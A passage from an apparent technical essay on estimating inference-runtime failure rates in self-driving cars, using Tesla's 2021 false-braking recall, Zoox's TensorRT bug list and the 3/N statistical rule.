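Zoox also keeps a collection of small networks that TensorRT could not convert correctly, along with NVIDIA's reference numbers for the bugs. Its engineers run the collection on each new version of TensorRT to see which bugs NVIDIA has fixed. The collection would help estimate how many bugs affect production networks, but the article doesn't give its size or contents. Other companies may well keep similar private lists.

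### Recalls

US law requires carmakers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) contains Tesla's explanation of a fault that disturbed neural networks in cars on the road.

On 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a new software version to cars in the early-access group for its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance system. Each car's computer has two chips, one of which sleeps while the parked car is in certain standby modes. When a car woke from one of these modes, the new version could break communication between the chips. The video networks on the affected chip then ran less regularly than normal. The software could then calculate negative speeds for nearby vehicles, and the car could sound a collision warning or brake for no reason.

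Tesla does not explain how irregular timing led to negative speeds, but a simplified example shows one way it could. Suppose two cars drive at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart. The rear car's software calculates the front car's position in two frames, 0.1 seconds apart, by adding the measured gap to its own position. Between the frames, the rear car advances 2 metres and the gap stays the same, so the software estimates the front car's speed as 20 metres per second.

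If a timing error makes the software combine the second frame with the rear car's position from 0.15 seconds earlier, that position is 3 metres too far back, so the front car seems to have moved 1 metre backwards in 0.1 seconds. Its apparent speed is −10 metres per second, as if it were driving towards the rear car. The software would predict a collision in one second and brake hard, although the network had measured the gap correctly in both frames.

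Customers began reporting false warnings and braking the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it turned off the warning and emergency-braking functions or restored an earlier version. By that evening, its engineers could reliably reproduce the fault and had written a fix, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday. Tesla counted 11,728 affected cars and 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

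The fault was in the communication between two chips, not in a compiler, and Tesla does not blame the software that runs the networks. It resembles a timing failure in an inference runtime, because the car acted on wrong values even though the networks had not failed. Drivers heard a chime and saw a message when the car braked, but they could not have learned from the warning that the chips had lost contact.

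This case also illustrates a systematic fault. Tesla estimated that 100% of the affected cars had the defect, but far fewer than 1% of owners reported it in those two days. All the cars ran the same software, so the reports depended on which owners used standby modes, then drove near other vehicles, and complained.

Most other public records of driver-assistance defects describe only the car's behaviour. In an information request to Tesla about unexplained braking, NHTSA defined the alleged defect as braking "with no imminent collision hazard present", without warning and at random. That definition would fit Tesla's October 2021 fault, but it would also fit braking caused by a late result, a wrong setting in the braking software, or a network that mistakes a shadow for a car.

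Tesla's recall of February 2023 is also described by the car's behaviour. NHTSA (2024) summarises it as a risk that cars with the "Full Self-Driving" beta might act unsafely around intersections. The 2026 recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, concerned closed freeway lanes and directions from police officers, and public accounts of them don't identify a software layer either. Describing defects by behaviour is sensible for a regulator, because the danger comes from what the car does. But it makes the recalls nearly useless for counting runtime bugs, since a behaviour can have several causes and one update may repair all of them.

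Recalls also cover only the defects that a company or regulator considers a safety risk. An ordinary software update may fix a runtime bug that slightly lowers a detector's accuracy, without any public filing.

### Why the records give no rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a measure of exposure, such as hours of driving. The Tesla filing, though unusually complete, gives the number of reports but not the hours that the 11,728 cars drove before Tesla intervened. The table shows how strongly the failure rate depends on those hours.

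| Assumed driving per car | Total driving | Hours per report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5,864 hours | 150 |
| 2 hours | 23,456 hours | 601 |
| 5 hours | 58,640 hours | 1,504 |

Hours are probably the wrong unit as well. The fault could arise when a car woke from standby, so the number of wake-ups would be a better measure of exposure. A car that never used standby could drive for years without the fault. The 39 reports are not a reliable count of events either, since some may be unrelated and some drivers probably didn't report a false alarm.

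Apollo and Autoware have hundreds of recorded bugs, but anyone can download the software, and nobody counts the hours it runs in cars, simulators and offices. An increase in bug fixes may therefore reflect more users, more developers or more code rather than more failures per hour.

Commercial fleet operators know their mileage, the software version in each car and how often each program crashes, but they keep most of this private. Even their own engineers have trouble finding the cause of a silent error. If a detector misses a pedestrian once every 100 hours because of its own limits, and a runtime bug causes one more miss every 10,000 hours, only about one miss in 100 comes from the runtime. Engineers would have to replay about 100 misses in the training framework to find one that the bug caused.

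Engineers may see little reason to check the compiler when a detector misses a pedestrian. They usually add similar scenes to the training data and retrain the network, which then goes through the same compiler. If the new weights no longer trigger the bug, the engineers conclude that the data were at fault. If the detector still fails, they may add more data.

### What zero failures can show

A company that has seen no runtime failures can still use the 3/N rule for failure-free driving, provided it knows its exposure. The rule assumes that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

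e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day covers 300,000 hours in 30 days. If no failures occur in that time, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/300,000, or one failure per 100,000 hours. With one failure in T hours of driving, the limit rises to about 4.7/T, and with two it rises to about 6.3/T.

The formula assumes that engineers recognise every failure. If they recognise only a fraction r, the limit becomes 3/(rT). For crashes, r may be close to 100%, because a crashed process leaves a log. For silent errors, it could be 1% or less. At 1%, the same month of driving shows only that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours.

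The driving hours must also cover the conditions of interest. If only 1% of the fleet's driving takes place in dense crowds, the company has 3,000 hours of evidence about crowds, and the limit there is again one failure in 1,000 hours.

Each new engine also restarts the count. If the company installs one halfway through the month, each version has at most 150,000 hours, and the limit for each doubles. Combining the two versions' hours is reasonable only if the change could not have affected the failures in question, which is hard to argue for a new compiler version.

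Finally, a thousand cars driving the same streets in one city meet many of the same scenes, so their combined hours contain less variety than the total suggests. Because those hours are not independent, the formula gives a limit that is too low for the next city.

A public bug list with no confirmed runtime failures on the road does not meet these conditions, because T is unknown, r is unknown and probably small, and the software changes from month to month. Dividing 3 by a company's published mileage would give a precise-looking number with no sound basis.

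### Rare or unrecognised

The sparse record may mean that runtime failures in working vehicles are rare, and some evidence supports this. Carmakers run a few fixed networks and can test each one on the target chip, whereas Scalpel and ThermalGuardian found faults using generated networks. ThermalGuardian also simulated clock changes. Many of the failures in user reports occur when a developer builds or starts an engine. Frequent, obvious problems also come to light quickly, as Tesla's did within a day.

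Memory and concurrency errors together caused 21 of the 499 bugs that Garcia and colleagues studied. The researchers take the small number of reports as a sign that such errors are probably infrequent. That inference is fair for errors that crash a program, as most of the memory errors did.

The other explanation is that failures occur but nobody attributes them to the runtime, and the documented silent errors support it. Zoox's engineers compared two versions of TensorRT with TensorFlow, and the BEVFusion user had a newer version that worked. Without those comparisons, the only evidence would have been a slightly worse segmentation and a detector that found nothing, both of which look like problems with the network.

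Both readings would lead to a shortage of reports, so the shortage can't show which is right. It does rule out large, frequent runtime errors, because accuracy tests or early complaints would expose them. Large errors with a rare trigger could still go undetected, as could small errors that recur constantly, such as a slight loss in detecting distant pedestrians. Crashes in established fleets are probably uncommon, since repeated crashes are hard to overlook. For silent errors, the public evidence is too weak to support even a rough estimate of how often they occur.

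A carmaker could use recordings it already has to estimate what share of missed objects the compiler and runtime cause. It could randomly sample 300 objects that its cars are known to have missed and replay each recording in the training framework. If the framework also misses all 300, the 3/N rule implies that the compiler and runtime cause fewer than 1% of the known misses. Covering misses that nobody noticed would require sampling random frames instead. This is much less efficient, since 36,000 frames cover only one hour of driving by one car at ten frames a second.
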